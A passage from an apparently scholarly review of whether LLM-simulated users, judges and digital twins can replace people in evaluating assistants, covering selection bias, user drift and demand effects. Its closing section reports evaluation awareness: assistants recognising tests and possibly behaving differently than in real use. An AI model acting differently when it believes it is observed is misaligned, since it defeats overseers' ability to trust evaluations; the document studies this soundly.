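*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested how well simulated users can replace people in comparisons of assistants. The researchers recruited 107 people through an online marketplace for paid tasks and collected 909 conversations with nine language models. In 450 of these the assistant tutored the person in maths, and in the other 459 it helped them write an email, a blog post or a story. People chose their own problem or topic, talked for more than 20 minutes on average, and rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users in new conversations with the same assistants, and a separate copy of GPT-4o rated the assistants.

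Given plain instructions, the simulator wrote polite messages that spelled out all its reasoning. In tutoring they averaged about 90 words, compared with 16 for real students. Dou and colleagues therefore gave it profiles of individual users, including what they knew, how they wrote and how they responded to corrections. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical. For their main test, they grouped the conversations into 27 combinations of assistant and difficulty, or assistant and document type. With profiles, the correlation between simulated and human ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing. Each simulated conversation cost about ten cents, compared with more than five dollars for a human one.

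This improvement is partly circular. GPT-4o had extracted the profiles from the same human conversations that the simulator was supposed to match, so the profiles already described how each student had behaved with a tutor on that problem. An evaluator simulating new users would not have this information, so the gain might be smaller.

The agreement also depends heavily on the kind of result:

| Comparison of simulated and human ratings | Maths tutoring | Writing |
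|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.24 to 0.38 | 0.25 to 0.34 |
| 27 groups of conversations | 0.55 to 0.77 | 0.26 to 0.71 |
| Ranking of the nine assistants | 0.85 to 0.97 | 0.17 to 0.47 |

The ranges cover eleven versions of the simulator. In tutoring, even the versions without profiles ranked the assistants almost as people did. Correlations for single conversations are low partly because human ratings vary from person to person. When two people worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, their ratings differed by more than a point in 56% of cases.

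The simulator ranked the assistants poorly in writing because people rated most of them almost equally. Seven of the nine had average human ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, and only the two small Phi-3 models fell clearly below. With the full profiles, Spearman's correlation for the ranking was 0.37, while Pearson's correlation, which accounts for the size of the differences, was 0.93. The simulator separated the weak assistants from the rest but did not order the rest correctly. When real differences are this small, a slight error that varies between assistants can change the ranking, and the human ranking is also partly due to chance.

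Dou and colleagues then used their best simulators to rank 18 assistants, including newer ones that their participants had never used. On writing tasks, ten of the 18 received interaction scores between 9.02 and 9.10. The human data don't support any particular order among those ten.

In tutoring, the gap between real and simulated students also differed by assistant. After working with GPT-4 Turbo, 65% of real students reached the right answer, compared with 84% of simulated ones. For Mistral Large 2, the figures were 70% and 64%. This looks like the reversal in the invented example, but each figure comes from only about 50 conversations, so chance may account for much of it. The real and simulated students also did not work on exactly the same problems.

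The versions whose messages most resembled those of real users did not always agree best with people's ratings of the assistants. An evaluator who wants a ranking should therefore check the ranking itself, even if the simulated conversations look convincing.

### Predicting the effects of experiments

Social scientists have tested simulated effects on a larger scale. The economist John Horton made an early case for optimism in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023). Economists have long reasoned about *homo economicus*, an imaginary, perfectly rational person. Horton proposed using a language model in a similar way, as a *homo silicus*. Researchers would give it information and preferences, then observe what it chooses. They could try many designs cheaply and test the most promising ones on real people.

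The best evidence for this use comes from an archive of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, in which different groups read different messages and then answered the same questions. In a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 answer in the role of many different Americans and compared its average answers across the messages. The simulated effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, which made them at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that had not yet been published, so the model was not just recalling results from its training data.

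The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants and again reports a strong correlation. In a second archive of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, the correlation was lower but comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts. In the main archive, the model systematically overestimated effect sizes. Its estimates were about twice the real size, according to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who reviewed the findings.

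Simulated effects can correlate highly with real ones and still be exaggerated in this way. If three messages really change opinions by 1, 2 and 4 points and the simulation gives 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is perfect but every effect is doubled. A researcher could still use the simulation to choose the best message, but could easily make the wrong decision about whether any of them is worth the expense. A follow-up study planned from the simulated effects would also be too small, because the number of participants needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size. If the real effect is half what the simulation predicted, the study needs four times as many people as planned.

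Models exaggerate effects by different amounts, so a correction that works for one simulator, such as halving its effects, may fail for another. *LLMs in the Lab* compared simulated and human data on a maths task and a social judgement task. ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity all reproduced the direction of the human effects, but Gemini consistently made them too large, while Perplexity came closest to their real size.

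The direction of an effect carries over less reliably when the effect depends on circumstances. *The AI interviewer* summarizes a replication by Cui and colleagues, who repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. The model reproduced 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions. A main effect is the average difference that one condition makes, and an interaction is a change in that difference when something else changes. In Falk and Heckman's terms, an interaction shows that the function is not separable, so a simulator that misses interactions is unreliable in the very cases where results stop carrying over. Many alignment questions concern interactions, such as whether memory makes an assistant more sycophantic mainly with users who push back.

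Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, used a large language model to forecast the conclusions of 276 field experiments from the economics literature, and about 78% of the forecasts were correct. The model was right nearly every time about some conclusions and wrong nearly every time about others. It did especially poorly on experiments about complex social issues. Its wrong answers were as consistent as its right ones, so asking it again would not have exposed the mistakes.

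Optimists about simulation do not deny most of these faults. According to a Stanford (2025) news article on work by Jacy Reese Anthis and other researchers, Anthis concedes that language models often give answers that are biased, sycophantic or too uniform, and that they generalize poorly to new settings. Anthis still thought that simple methods had already produced promising results and that another year of work could bring substantial improvements. For average effects in text-based surveys, the evidence of 2026 largely justifies using simulations to choose what to test next, but not trusting the effect sizes they predict.

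### Simulating particular people

A *digital twin* is a simulated person built to answer as a specific individual would, usually from a long record of that individual's earlier answers. In an early study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. People don't answer a survey exactly the same way twice, so the researchers divided each twin's accuracy by the accuracy with which the person reproduced their own answers two weeks later. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the interview-based twins scored 0.83 on a general social survey, compared with 0.74 for simulated people based on demographic facts alone. The twins scored only 0.66 in economic games.

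Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) built Twin-2K-500, a public set of digital twins based on more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the twins were about 88% as accurate as the people themselves were when asked again, and that they reproduced about half of the behavioural effects tested.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave the same twins a harder test. They invited the original participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, from attitudes to hiring algorithms to willingness to share an article, and put the same questions to the twins. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins' average accuracy was 0.748. That sounds respectable until one compares it with the alternatives:

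| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The correlation here compares people with one another on the same question, so equally accurate simulations can have different correlations. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Simulated people based on demographics might both answer 3, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Both sets of simulations are off by one point per person, but only the full twins rank the two people correctly.

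The twins' answers also varied less than the real answers in 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues estimate that the twins' average on a typical question was only about as accurate as the average of ten real people. The twins showed the well-known preference for default options in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new one, perhaps because the model's training data included descriptions of the classic version.

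Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how the same twins could look good in one study and poor in the next. They divide each answer into parts:

answer = average answer to the question + the person's stable deviation + noise

A model can score well on accuracy by predicting the average answer to each question and ignoring how the person differs from it. In four public datasets, including those of Toubia and Peng, the models' predictions accounted for between 1.8% and 10.8% of the variation in people's deviations from the average. Ahn and colleagues also tried a much cruder method, predicting that each person would give the other participants' average answer, and it was more accurate than the language model in all four datasets. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a twin has captured anything about its person. The cruder method still can't replace a twin in practice,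 because an evaluator with a new question has no such average to use.

Noise in people's answers does not explain why the digital twins predict individuals poorly. Participants in Twin-2K-500 answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation in their deviations from the average answer was stable. Most of the stable part was specific to the question. For example, someone who rates most answers generously may still dislike being flattered. The language model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, whereas people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%.

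Better models and more training have not solved the problem so far. In Peng's data, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro recovered less about individuals than the older GPT-4.1, although the comparison does not include models released in late 2026. Training GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers made its predictions vary almost as much as real answers do, but it recovered even less of what was particular to each person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar weakness in personality questionnaires, where most models stayed close to the population average or to their own default answers, and GPT-4 did better in a few cases.

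These failures matter a great deal when a simulated person has to show whether an assistant suits a particular user, as in tests of personalized assistants, but little when an evaluator wants only an average or, as with the simulated judges in PRISM-X, a ranking. The twins did best on ten questions about support for policies, which their records probably addressed most directly. On those questions, the model recovered question-specific differences that accounted for 13.4% of the variation in deviations, compared with 0.4% on 29 others. Ahn and colleagues cannot say whether the records lacked information on those 29 or the model failed to use it. If the records lacked it, a few of a user's past verdicts on assistants would be more useful to a simulator than several hundred answers about their personality.

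## Selection: whom a simulated person stands for

An evaluator who wants only an average still has to know which people it describes. Results from a study with real people describe those who agreed to take part, who may differ from everyone else. Simulation avoids the problem of people declining, but the simulator's training and instructions determine whose behaviour it imitates.

### When volunteers respond differently

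Suppose researchers want to know whether a warning label makes people less likely to accept an assistant's wrong answers. They invite 100 people and 40 agree to take part. Without the label, the volunteers would accept 30% of the wrong answers and the other 60 would accept 40%. The label lowers the volunteers' rate by 10 points, to 20%, but would lower the others' rate by only 5 points, to 35%.

Al-Ubaydli and List distinguish two mistakes that the researchers could make here. The first is ordinary selection bias. If they compare volunteers who saw the label (20%) with people who never joined and never saw it (40%), the label seems to reduce errors by 20 points, but the two groups would have differed by 10 points even without it. Al-Ubaydli and List find the same mistake in reports on Head Start, an American preschool programme. Parents who care most about schooling may be the most likely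 to enrol their children, and those children would then have done better even without the programme. Researchers can remove this bias by showing the label to a random half of the volunteers and comparing the two halves, which gives the correct effect of 10 points.

That figure is correct only for volunteers. If q is the share of people who join, τ₁ the average effect on them and τ₀ the average effect on everyone else, the average effect on all the people invited is qτ₁ + (1 − q)τ₀. The experiment measures τ₁, so its error as an estimate for the whole group is

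τ₁ − [qτ₁ + (1 − q)τ₀] = (1 − q)(τ₁ − τ₀)

In the example this is 0.6 × 5 = 3 points, so the true average effect is 7 points rather than 10. Al-Ubaydli and List call this problem *treatment-specific selection bias*. Randomization doesn't reduce it, and neither does a larger study if the same kinds of people keep declining.

List (2026), in *Two Selection Problems, One Bias Term*, shows that the same formula describes the bias from people choosing to join an experiment and the bias from people choosing their own treatment. Economists reject studies in which people chose their own treatment, yet they routinely accept experiments that people chose to enter. Suppose the effect's standard deviation across people equals its average, and the effect correlates at 0.3 with willingness to join. These values are assumed, but they are not extreme. By List's formula, the experiment would then overstate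 the average effect by about 24% if half of those invited take part, and by about 53% if a tenth do.

The evaluation organization METR (2026) ran into this problem when it measured how much AI speeds up software developers. The experiment required participants to do some tasks without AI, and a growing number of developers declined because they did not want to work without it. METR thinks this probably made its estimate of the speedup too low, since the developers who declined may well have gained the most from AI.

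Volunteers do not always differ from other people. In *Self-Selection and Variations in the Laboratory Measurement of Other-Regarding Preferences*, Anderson, Burks and colleagues (2012) invited trainee truck drivers to play a cooperation game during their course, and 91% agreed. The trainees cooperated about as much as adults who had volunteered in response to a poster, which counts against the idea that experiments attract unusually generous people. College students cooperated less than either group. The study compared only levels of cooperation, so the two adult groups might still respond differently to a treatment.

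Researchers sometimes try to correct for participation bias by giving more weight to the kinds of people who are underrepresented in their sample. This works only if volunteers respond like non-volunteers of the same kind. Frijters, Kong and Liu, in *Who is Coming to the Artefactual Field Experiment?*, compared rural migrants in a Chinese city who joined an experiment with the wider group they came from. Those who joined were more educated and worked fewer hours. Wealth and marriage were also related to self-employment differently among them, and matching the two groups on wealth would not remove that difference.

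Volunteers can also be the right people to study. List points out that the bias disappears when people enter the experiment for the same reasons they will later enter the programme. Most people choose whether to use a chatbot, so its developer needs to know about likely users rather than the whole public. But a person who joins a study for £12 an hour may have little in common with one who opens a chatbot to ask about a failing marriage. And when a company replaces its telephone line with an assistant, its customers may not have chosen to use one.

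### Whose behaviour a simulator imitates

A simulator first learns how people behave from its training text, which overrepresents people who write a lot. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which language models' opinions were closest to those of Western countries and of wealthy and liberal groups. On subjective questions, such as whether a message is polite, models' answers were closer to those of White raters than to those of Black or Asian raters.

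Developers then train the model further to make it a helpful and inoffensive assistant, which can suppress the behaviour that an evaluator wants to observe. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) asked simulated Americans to read a statement for or against making border security a priority, then to say how much priority the government should give to reducing illegal immigration. With Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator, the choice of statement made almost no difference to the answers. Lin and colleagues suspect that this is because Google trained the model to take neutral positions on sensitive topics, though they tested only ten simulated people with it.

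The persona is the only one of these influences that an evaluator fully controls, and it leaves most of a person unspecified. "A 30-year-old man" could be an athlete or someone disabled by illness, and the model fills in the rest. A researcher who recruits too few older people can see the shortfall by counting them, but no comparable count shows how much each group contributed to the way a simulator portrays a typical customer.

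Simulated members of a group also tend to be too much alike. The digital twins described earlier varied less than the real people on almost every question. In a more extreme example, from *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) offered Coca-Cola at various prices to 500 simulated shoppers with different demographic profiles, using a prompt that fixed the price of a competing drink. The shoppers bought the Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more. Real demand falls gradually as the price rises, because some shoppers are loyal to a brand and others don't compare prices.

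This loss of variety may leave an average intact while hiding the cases that matter most for safety. For example, an assistant might abandon a correct answer only when a user objects four times. If real users object twice on average but one in ten objects four times, the assistant gives way in 10% of conversations. Simulated users who all object exactly twice would match the average but never trigger the failure. Running each persona thirty times would produce more conversations, but still no users who object four times.

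### One simulated customer and several groups of real ones

Seshadri and colleagues tested how well one simulated customer could represent different groups of people. They used retail tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, such as exchanging a keyboard or changing an order to fit the money left on a card. An assistant completes a task if it leaves the shop's database in the one correct state and gives the customer all the information they asked for. GPT-4o was the assistant throughout.

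To choose the tasks, the researchers ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer. They then grouped the tasks into six difficulty levels by the number of successful runs, from zero to five, and picked three from each level. This gave 18 tasks with an average simulated success rate of 50%. Participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups, and each attempted four tasks. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary.

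The study's main measure is the calibration error, which compares success with real and simulated customers at each level of difficulty:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the success rate with participants at level i, sᵢ is the rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is the share of participants' attempts at that level. With American participants, the assistant succeeded 45.2% of the time and the calibration error was 15.1 points. Participants succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at tasks that had always failed in simulation, but in only 39.0% of attempts at tasks that had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation.

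| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

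The average success rate was 50% with the simulated customer and 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English. The calibration error of 11.7 points shows that these averages are close partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. A developer who used the simulation to find which tasks needed work would often have chosen the wrong ones.

Some of the calibration error probably comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. A task that succeeds 20% of the time in the long run has about a one in three chance of failing five times in a row and landing in the hardest group. Participants would then do better than 0% on it even if the simulator were perfect. A fresh set of simulated runs would have shown how much of the error came from sorting. But sorting cannot explain the difference between the two dialect groups, because the researchers compared both with the same simulated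 runs.

That difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group. With speakers of that dialect, the assistant more often chose the right action but got its details wrong (39.0% of tasks, against 25.2% for speakers of Standard American English). Since the two groups differed in race as well as dialect, the study does not establish how much of the gap was due to language. The differences between countries were smaller and could easily be due to chance.

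The simulated customer used expressions such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of its messages, more than any group of participants, whose rates ranged from 15.6% to 24.0%. When Seshadri and colleagues told it to use them sparingly, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indians, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. They also gave the simulated customers names and cities typical of a country, which reduced the error by 7.9 points for Indian participants, increased it by 8.6 for Kenyans and hardly changed it for Nigerians. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that naming a group in the prompt will make the simulator more like that group.

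Replacing the simulator can change the results as much as changing the group of people. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same assistant succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. GPT-4o and Kimi-K2-Thinking gave rates in between. Sonnet 4.5 may have seen the benchmark during its training, so it did not necessarily imitate a customer better. A developer who upgraded the simulator between two tests could easily mistake this nine-point rise for an improvement in the assistant.

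### Simulated people who change with the treatment

In an experiment with people, random assignment makes the groups similar before the treatment begins, and the treatment cannot change what participants were like beforehand. A simulator infers what a participant is like from everything in its prompt, including the treatment, so changing the treatment can also change who is being simulated.

Lin and colleagues call the result *user drift*. Their example compares two health coaches, each talking to a simulated 30-year-old man described the same way in the prompt. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms, so the simulator may start to play a serious athlete. The other speaks more generally, so the simulator may play someone less active.

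In a simulated experiment, the measured difference is therefore the sum of two parts:

observed difference = true effect + difference caused by user drift

Suppose any client would be one point more satisfied with the technical coach than with the other coach, but athletes rate every coach two points lower than other people do. If the technical coach gets only athletes and the other coach gets none, the technical coach will score one point lower despite being better. Randomization removes this selection bias from experiments with people. Assigning both coaches to every persona does not remove it from a simulation, because the same persona can describe different clients, and which one is simulated can depend on the coach.

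Gui and Toubia had GPT-4o mini simulate customers deciding whether to buy each of 40 supermarket products at prices from zero to twice the usual level, and put the same questions to about 1,000 Americans. The Americans' demand fell as prices rose, but the simulated customers' demand rose at first and fell only at higher prices. When Gui and Toubia asked the model to fill in details that the prompt had left out, a higher price today led it to report a higher price on the last visit, more expensive competing products and a later expiry date. These things go together in everyday data, but an experimenter who changes one price wants to know the effect of that change with everything else held constant.

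They trace the problem to an ambiguous question. "The price is $5" can mean that someone set the price at $5 as a test, or that the customer happens to be in a shop where the product costs $5. The two readings have different answers, and a model trained mostly on records of ordinary life will tend to answer based on the second.

Lin and colleagues looked for drift with *negative control outcomes*, which are facts about the user that the treatment could not have changed. After the border-security statement, for example, they asked about the simulated person's race and citizenship. They measured the distance between the answers under the two statements as half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares giving each answer. If 50% called themselves Republicans after one statement and 30% after the other, and everyone else called themselves Democrats, the distance would be 0.2. They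 found substantial differences in most of the simulators they tested, both in the survey and in conversations where an assistant praised or criticized a book or film.

Some of their control questions were better than others, because a leading statement about the border might really change how a person describes their politics but cannot change their race. The distance is also above zero by chance in any finite sample, so a small value does not prove drift.

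Lin and colleagues try to reduce this drift by describing the simulated person in more detail. They ask the simulated user further questions under both conditions, pick one set of answers at random, and add it to the persona. They then restart the experiment with the same expanded persona in both conditions, and repeat the process until the control answers become similar enough. In the survey, adding region, income, education and marital status at first made the drift worse for several models, while questions closely related to the topic reduced it. The method also worked for many models in the book and film conversations, but had little effect on GPT-OSS-20B. The estimated treatment effects became more stable as the personas grew. But Lin and colleagues did not run these experiments with people, so the stable estimates could still be wrong.

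Gui and Toubia are more wary of adding details, because whatever the prompt mentions has too much influence on a simulated customer. The all-or-nothing demand for Coca-Cola appeared after they had added the competitor's price to keep that price from drifting. In another test, they gradually expanded the personas from 14 to 30 characteristics, and the predictions became more accurate at first and then got worse.

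They propose instead describing the experiment in the prompt, telling the model that the price was drawn at random from a stated range and that the customer sees only one price and does not know it was random. The revised prompt improved predictions for every GPT model they tested, by 1% to more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the predicted probability of a purchase fell from 0.53 to 0.40, which is still far too large to be useful. Training the model on human answers about other kinds of product helped much more, reducing the error to 0.134 with the original prompt and 0.113 with the revised one.

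The revised prompt also asked the model to predict what a customer would do instead of acting as one, which may explain some of the improvement. This makes the prompt better suited to simulated judges than to simulated users, because the model has to act as a user to write realistic messages. For simulated users, the control questions are easier to adopt than the revised prompt. An evaluator comparing a flattering assistant with a blunt one could ask each simulated user afterwards about their education and how much they knew about the topic before the conversation. If users of the two assistants answered differently, the evaluator would know that the comparison involved different kinds of user.

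### Choosing sites and tasks

The places where researchers run a test can be as unrepresentative as the people who join it. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, studied 111 randomized trials covering 8.6 million American households. In each trial, the company Opower sent some households letters comparing their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggesting ways to use less. Few households opted out, so participation bias was not a serious concern.

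Allcott used detailed data from the first ten sites to predict the savings at the next 101. Even after he adjusted for differences between households, the predictions were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points of electricity use. That error was large, since the programme's usual saving was about 2%, according to media reports. The early sites tended to be in environmentalist areas, where electricity companies were more eager to try the programme and customers responded more strongly. Companies also tended to start with households that used a lot of electricity and had more to save.

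Ten successful replications had therefore produced a misleading forecast. Replication averages out differences between sites only if the programme's average effect is the same at the tested sites as in the places where it will run. Choosing sites at random would achieve this, but it is hard. When the US government evaluated its job-training programme in the 1980s, the researchers hoped to select sites at random, but only 16 of the 200 sites they approached agreed to take part.

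Journals also introduce selection when they choose which results to publish. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared published trials of nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented, with all the trials run by two large American units that test nudges for governments. The average nudge increased take-up by 8.7 percentage points in the academic papers and by 1.4 in the units' trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Selective publication could distort paired studies of simulators in the same way. With only a few dozen people in each group, chance can make a simulator appear to match real people very well or very badly, and either result makes a more attractive paper than a mixed one.

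Benchmark designers select tasks too, and they have good reasons to prefer tasks that a language model can easily act out. In τ-bench, the simulated customer receives written instructions, which often include what to ask for next if the assistant refuses. The task also needs a single correct outcome so that a program can score it. Customers who want to complain but don't know what remedy to ask for are harder to script and score, so they are likely to be left out.

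If the simulation gap is larger on these missing tasks, a paired study on the benchmark will make simulation look more reliable than it is. Suppose simulated users overstate success by 5 points on simple exchanges and by 20 points on vague complaints. A benchmark with nine exchanges for every complaint would show an average gap of 6.5 points, but a company that received equal numbers of each would face a gap of 12.5 points. An evaluator could get closer to the company's figure by drawing tasks at random from the company's real requests and reporting how many the simulator could not act out.

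## Scrutiny: how being observed changes behaviour

Even when researchers recruit the right people and choose the right tasks, participants know that they are in a study. Levitt and List call this *scrutiny*, a term that covers three influences. People may behave differently when someone is watching or recording them. Participants who suspect what a study is meant to show may act in ways that support it, which psychologists call a *demand effect*. People may also behave differently when they are not anonymous.

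These influences can occur separately. In an anonymous online study, a participant may still guess that the study is about flattery and rate a flattering assistant lower. A shopper in front of a security camera knows they are being recorded but has no study hypothesis to guess.

### Observation and anonymity

Observation can change behaviour even when no experimenter is watching. Levitt and List describe a British fruit farm that paid pickers according to their output relative to one another, so a fast worker cost colleagues money. Pickers held back for each other's sake only when their colleagues could see how much they picked. Haley and Fessler (2005) came closer to isolating the feeling of being watched by putting a picture of eyes on the screen where people played a dictator game. The share who gave something rose from 55% to 88%.

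Hoffman and colleagues (1994) ran the best-known test of anonymity. In an ordinary dictator game, 22 of 48 players (46%) gave away at least $3 of their $10. When the experimenter could not find out who had given what, only 12 of 77 (16%) did. The researchers concluded that much of the apparent generosity came from concern about what others might think.

The difference is too large to put down to chance, but its meaning is disputed. Levitt and List acknowledge that data from Laury and Taylor (1995) and from Bolton, Zwick and Katok (1998) cast doubt on it. They also mention that an experimenter who takes elaborate steps to hide the players' choices may give the impression that players are expected to keep the money. Part of the fall from 46% to 16% could therefore be a demand effect.

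List and colleagues (2004) protected anonymity in a less conspicuous way. They told participants to answer "no" if they had not contributed to a common fund or if their mother was born in the first half of the year. A "no" therefore doesn't reveal whether a particular person contributed, but the researchers can still estimate the share who did. If half of all mothers were born in the first half of the year, only half of the contributors will answer "yes", so 20% "yes" answers would mean that about 40% contributed. More people contributed as their decisions became less anonymous, which is the same direction as Hoffman's result.

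### Bounding the effect of guesswork

Levitt and List quote the psychologist Martin Orne, who thought in 1962 that participants would accept almost any request after hearing the "quasi-magical phrase" that this was an experiment. How far this compliance goes is hard to measure because researchers cannot see what participants have guessed about the experiment.

The economists de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, get around this by giving participants a guess. They signal to one group that the researchers want a high response and to another that they want a low one. Let a⁺ and a⁻ be the two groups' average responses, and a⁰ the average if nobody had tried to please the researchers. Then

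a⁻ ≤ a⁰ ≤ a⁺

as long as people move towards what they think the researchers want, and the deliberate signals are strong enough to outweigh any hints in the ordinary instructions.

The same method puts bounds on the size of an effect. Suppose dictators give between $1.80 and $2.20 on an ordinary screen, depending on the signal, and between $2.60 and $3.00 on a screen with eyes. The smallest possible effect is then $2.60 − $2.20 = $0.40, and the largest is $3.00 − $1.80 = $1.20. Since even the smallest is above zero, guesswork could have changed the size of the effect but could not have produced all of it.

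Across 11 classic tasks, the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, so de Quidt and colleagues consider typical demand effects modest. If gifts in a dictator game had a standard deviation of $2, that would be 26 cents. The evidence comes from seven experiments with around 19,000 participants. According to a World Bank blog post, most of them took part online through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. A researcher in the same room might exert more pressure.

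Hoffman and colleagues found a fall of about 0.6 standard deviations on the same scale. The two results are compatible because everyone in de Quidt's experiments knew they were in a study, whichever signal they received, so the bounds do not measure the effect of being observed. Even if an evaluator shows that participants are not trying to please the researchers, the evaluator still does not know whether they would confide in an assistant as freely as they do at home.

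### Socially desirable answers from simulators

Training can lead a language model playing a participant to give answers that make that person look good, even though the model has no reputation to protect. The prompt may also reveal what the researcher hopes to find.

Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, had three models play 5,441 respondents to an American election survey from 2020. For questions with one socially desirable option, such as more public spending on health insurance for people who cannot afford it, they measured

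desirability gap = share of simulated people choosing it − share of real people choosing it

For questions with an ordered scale, they compared average positions instead. The average gap was 0.22 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.12 for Llama-3.1-70B. Real respondents probably also gave some flattering answers, so the simulators exaggerated a human tendency. But on every question that had a desirable answer, that answer was also the more left-leaning one, so political bias in the models may account for part of the gap.

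Survey researchers often promise people that there are no right answers and that nobody will judge them. Chapala and colleagues gave the models the same promise. It made no reliable difference to the two Llama models and increased GPT-4.1-mini's average distance from the human answers from about 0.20 to 0.26. Chapala and colleagues also asked what "this respondent" would think instead of asking the question directly, and that change alone reliably reduced the distance for GPT-4.1-mini and the smaller Llama model.

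*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) used another technique that makes people more candid, but it failed with a language model trained to follow instructions. The technique uses short descriptions of imaginary people who differ in several characteristics at once, which makes it harder for respondents to see that a survey is about prejudice. In one survey, Germans imagined being landlords and rated how likely they were to invite each applicant to a viewing. On a five-point scale, they rated trans women 0.21 points lower than otherwise identical men. Llama-3.1-70B rated trans women 0.18 points lower than those men before its developer trained it to follow instructions, and 0.05 points higher afterwards.

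Weeber and colleagues doubt that the models really favour the groups they rated highly, because the same models tended to choose stereotyped answers on a multiple-choice test. They suspect that words such as "trans" trigger a response learned in training. They did not test this directly, and it cannot be the whole explanation, since one Mistral model favoured trans women even before such training. Still, anyone using the trained Llama model to simulate landlords would have missed a prejudice that the human survey found.

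Changing the form of the answer may help more than reassurance. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) gave nine models personas with known personality profiles. On ordinary rating scales, all the models shifted strongly towards socially desirable answers. The shift was much smaller when they had to choose between two equally desirable statements, and their answers still largely matched the intended profiles. An evaluator could similarly ask simulated judges which of two polite replies is more useful, instead of having them rate each one.

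Simulators can also infer the hypothesis being tested. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested models on classic psychological experiments and found that some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. This complicates Gui and Toubia's remedy for drift, which was to describe the experimental design in the prompt. Researchers usually keep human participants unaware of the design because knowing it encourages demand effects. Explaining the design to a simulator may therefore remove drift but introduce demand effects.

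De Quidt's method could measure this second bias. Suppose simulated users rate a flattering assistant above a blunt one. The evaluator repeats the ratings twice, adding to the prompt first that the researchers expect people to prefer the blunt assistant, then that they expect people to prefer the flattering one. If the flattering assistant wins both times, a hint in the original prompt is unlikely to explain its lead.

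People usually move towards what a researcher wants, but GPT-4.1-mini's response to the promise of no judgement shows that a simulator may move the opposite way. If it does, the method's two results are not bounds. The added line could also change what kind of person the model plays, so the evaluator should include control questions like those of Lin and colleagues.

Even valid bounds would measure only how much the simulator responds to hints. If simulated users give every assistant 9 out of 10 whatever the prompt says, the bounds will be very narrow, although real people might give the same assistants 6. Giving real participants the same hints would show whether the simulator is more suggestible than people, and comparing simulated and real ratings given without hints would reveal a constant bias.

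### Assistants that recognise a test

The assistant is also being observed, and it may recognise that it is in a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. If it then behaves differently from how it would in real use, the results will show only how it behaves in tests.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of six models to test whether that activity differs between test prompts and prompts typical of real use. In every model, a classifier given one prompt of each kind would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This does not show that the models use the information, and the classifiers may have relied partly on other differences between the two sets of prompts.

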